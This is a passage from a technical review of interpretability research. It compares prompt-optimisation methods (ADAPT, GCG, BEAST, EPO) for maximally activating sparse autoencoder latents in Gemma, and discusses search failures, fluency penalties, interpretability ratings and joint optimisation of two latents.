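If a latent's activations over a short text are 0, 8, 2 and 0, that text contributes 8/10 to the locality. If ten top examples all peak on "off" or "Off", the diversity is 1/10, because the score ignores case. Cardoso and colleagues sorted 1,000 latents per layer into a grid by these scores and sampled evenly from it to get 81 per layer.

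The *activation ratio* is the prompt's activation divided by that of the top corpus example, so a value above 1 means the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any corpus example did. For each pair of methods, the table gives the share of the 486 latents on which the first method reached a higher activation than the second.

| First method | Second method | Latents on which the first did better |
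|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

ADAPT had or tied for the highest mean activation ratio in all six layers. GCG led the other methods in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead of GCG in the last ones. GCG and BEAST seem to fail on different latents, which supports combining them. Cardoso and colleagues also claim that ADAPT has an advantage across types of latent, but they break the scores down only by layer. They sampled from every part of the grid, so it is unlikely that one type produced the whole lead, though ADAPT could still be worse on some types.

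EPO did poorly here but beat GCG on 92% of latents in ContextBench, mostly because the two comparisons had different rules. Graham and colleagues discarded text that was not fluent enough and let GCG improve only one prompt at a time. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency in the scores and gave GCG six independent prompts, while EPO split its search among more and less fluent variants. They also ran EPO for 50 iterations, compared with 150 in ContextBench and 300 in the Pythia-12B study. Their comparison left out EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, so nobody has tested whether ADAPT beats the best versions of EPO.

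One ADAPT run took about 80 seconds on a single NVIDIA A40 graphics card. At that speed, one run for every latent in one Gemma Scope layer would take 15 days, so ADAPT, like EPO, is too slow for surveying latents. It is more useful for studying a few directions that nobody has scanned a corpus for, such as one a researcher has just found.

All 486 latents come from the residual stream of one small model. A later version of ContextBench adds latents from the larger Llama 3.1 8B, but Graham and colleagues report results only for the Gemma latents. EPO worked on neurons in Pythia-12B, which is larger still, so model size alone may not be an obstacle, but each step is slower in larger models.

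### Why the search gets stuck

Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to study what goes wrong in optimisation, beginning with the gradient's predictions. They took prompts from throughout GCG's runs on 50 latents and tried new token changes on them. Half of the changes used tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest, and half used tokens that the model predicted.

A token's rank in the gradient's shortlist barely predicted whether swapping it in would raise the activation, but the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. Many helpful tokens among the model's predictions had middling gradient ranks, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. The gradient is therefore useful, but a search that relies on it alone will miss good swaps. This is the best evidence for ADAPT's use of both the gradient and the model's predictions.

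They next ran GCG repeatedly from the same two starting prompts, one generated by the model and the other made of random tokens. They used 50 latents, chosen to include many difficult ones. A latent's *hardness* is 1 divided by GCG's average activation ratio over the whole run, so a latent on which GCG averages half the corpus maximum has a hardness of 2.

Runs from the same start typically ended far apart, with a median gap between the best and the worst of 20% of the corpus maximum. The generated text gave better results than the random tokens in 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage, especially since the researchers had picked these two prompts because they did best and worst in the main test. Chance during the run seems to matter at least as much as the starting point, so it makes sense to run several independent attempts. Thompson and colleagues had needed 60 runs to describe one neuron.

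### Does fluency help?

A fluency penalty might keep the search from settling on gibberish with a low activation. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a constant penalty to GCG at four strengths, from 0.3 to 9. Stronger penalties lowered the activations across the whole set of latents. ADAPT's late penalty could still be harmless, since this test only covered constant ones.

Fluent prompts may also be easier to interpret. Three raters, including an author of the study, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples). The prompts came from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT. The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG. GCG prompts with higher activations also tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645),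 and nearly all those with higher activations than the corpus examples were readable.

This differs from images, where an optimised picture could activate a unit strongly and mean nothing to a person. Optimised text may be easier to interpret because even a garbled prompt consists of real tokens, and a reader can pick out the one that matters. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers added ten latents to the sample because their prompts had outperformed the corpus.

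The raters saw the corpus examples and a written explanation of the latent next to the prompts, so their ratings measure how well each prompt fitted what they had been shown, not what a person learns from it. A prompt that revealed something missing from the corpus, such as the same pattern in another language, could score at most 4. The studies of image networks asked people to predict which new photograph would activate a unit. Neither Cardoso and colleagues nor Graham and colleagues did the equivalent with new sentences, so it is unknown whether optimised prompts help people understand a latent better than corpus examples do.

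No work seems to have directly extended ADAPT since February 2026. *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) belongs to a different line of work that generates explanations of latents in words, whereas with ADAPT the reader has to infer an explanation from a prompt.

### Two latents at once

An optimised prompt can also answer questions that a list of corpus examples may not cover, such as what activates two latents together. Simply adding the two activations would not force the search to include both. Cardoso and colleagues instead maximised

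(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

where a and b are the activations. If a is 10 and b is 0, the result is 10. If both are 5, the sum is the same but the result is 5,120, so the search strongly prefers a balance.

One latent from layer 25 responds to text about the Marvel superhero films, and another responds to text about magnets. The prompt optimised for both contains the phrase "Stark magnet", which joins Tony Stark, the hero of the *Iron Man* films, to magnets. The prompt optimised for the Marvel latent and a third layer 25 latent, which responds to words like "bit" and "little", ends in "Avengers is bits".

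The method worked for pairs with one latent active over a long stretch of text and the other on a single token, and for the latents for Marvel and magnets, which are both broad. It can fail when both latents need a particular token, because the last position holds only one. Earlier trials on GPT-2 had the same difficulty with latents for legalisation and Wonder Woman, and a prompt about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis activated them on different tokens. Cardoso and colleagues published three successful prompts but no success rate, so the experiment shows that joint prompts are possible but not how often the search finds one.
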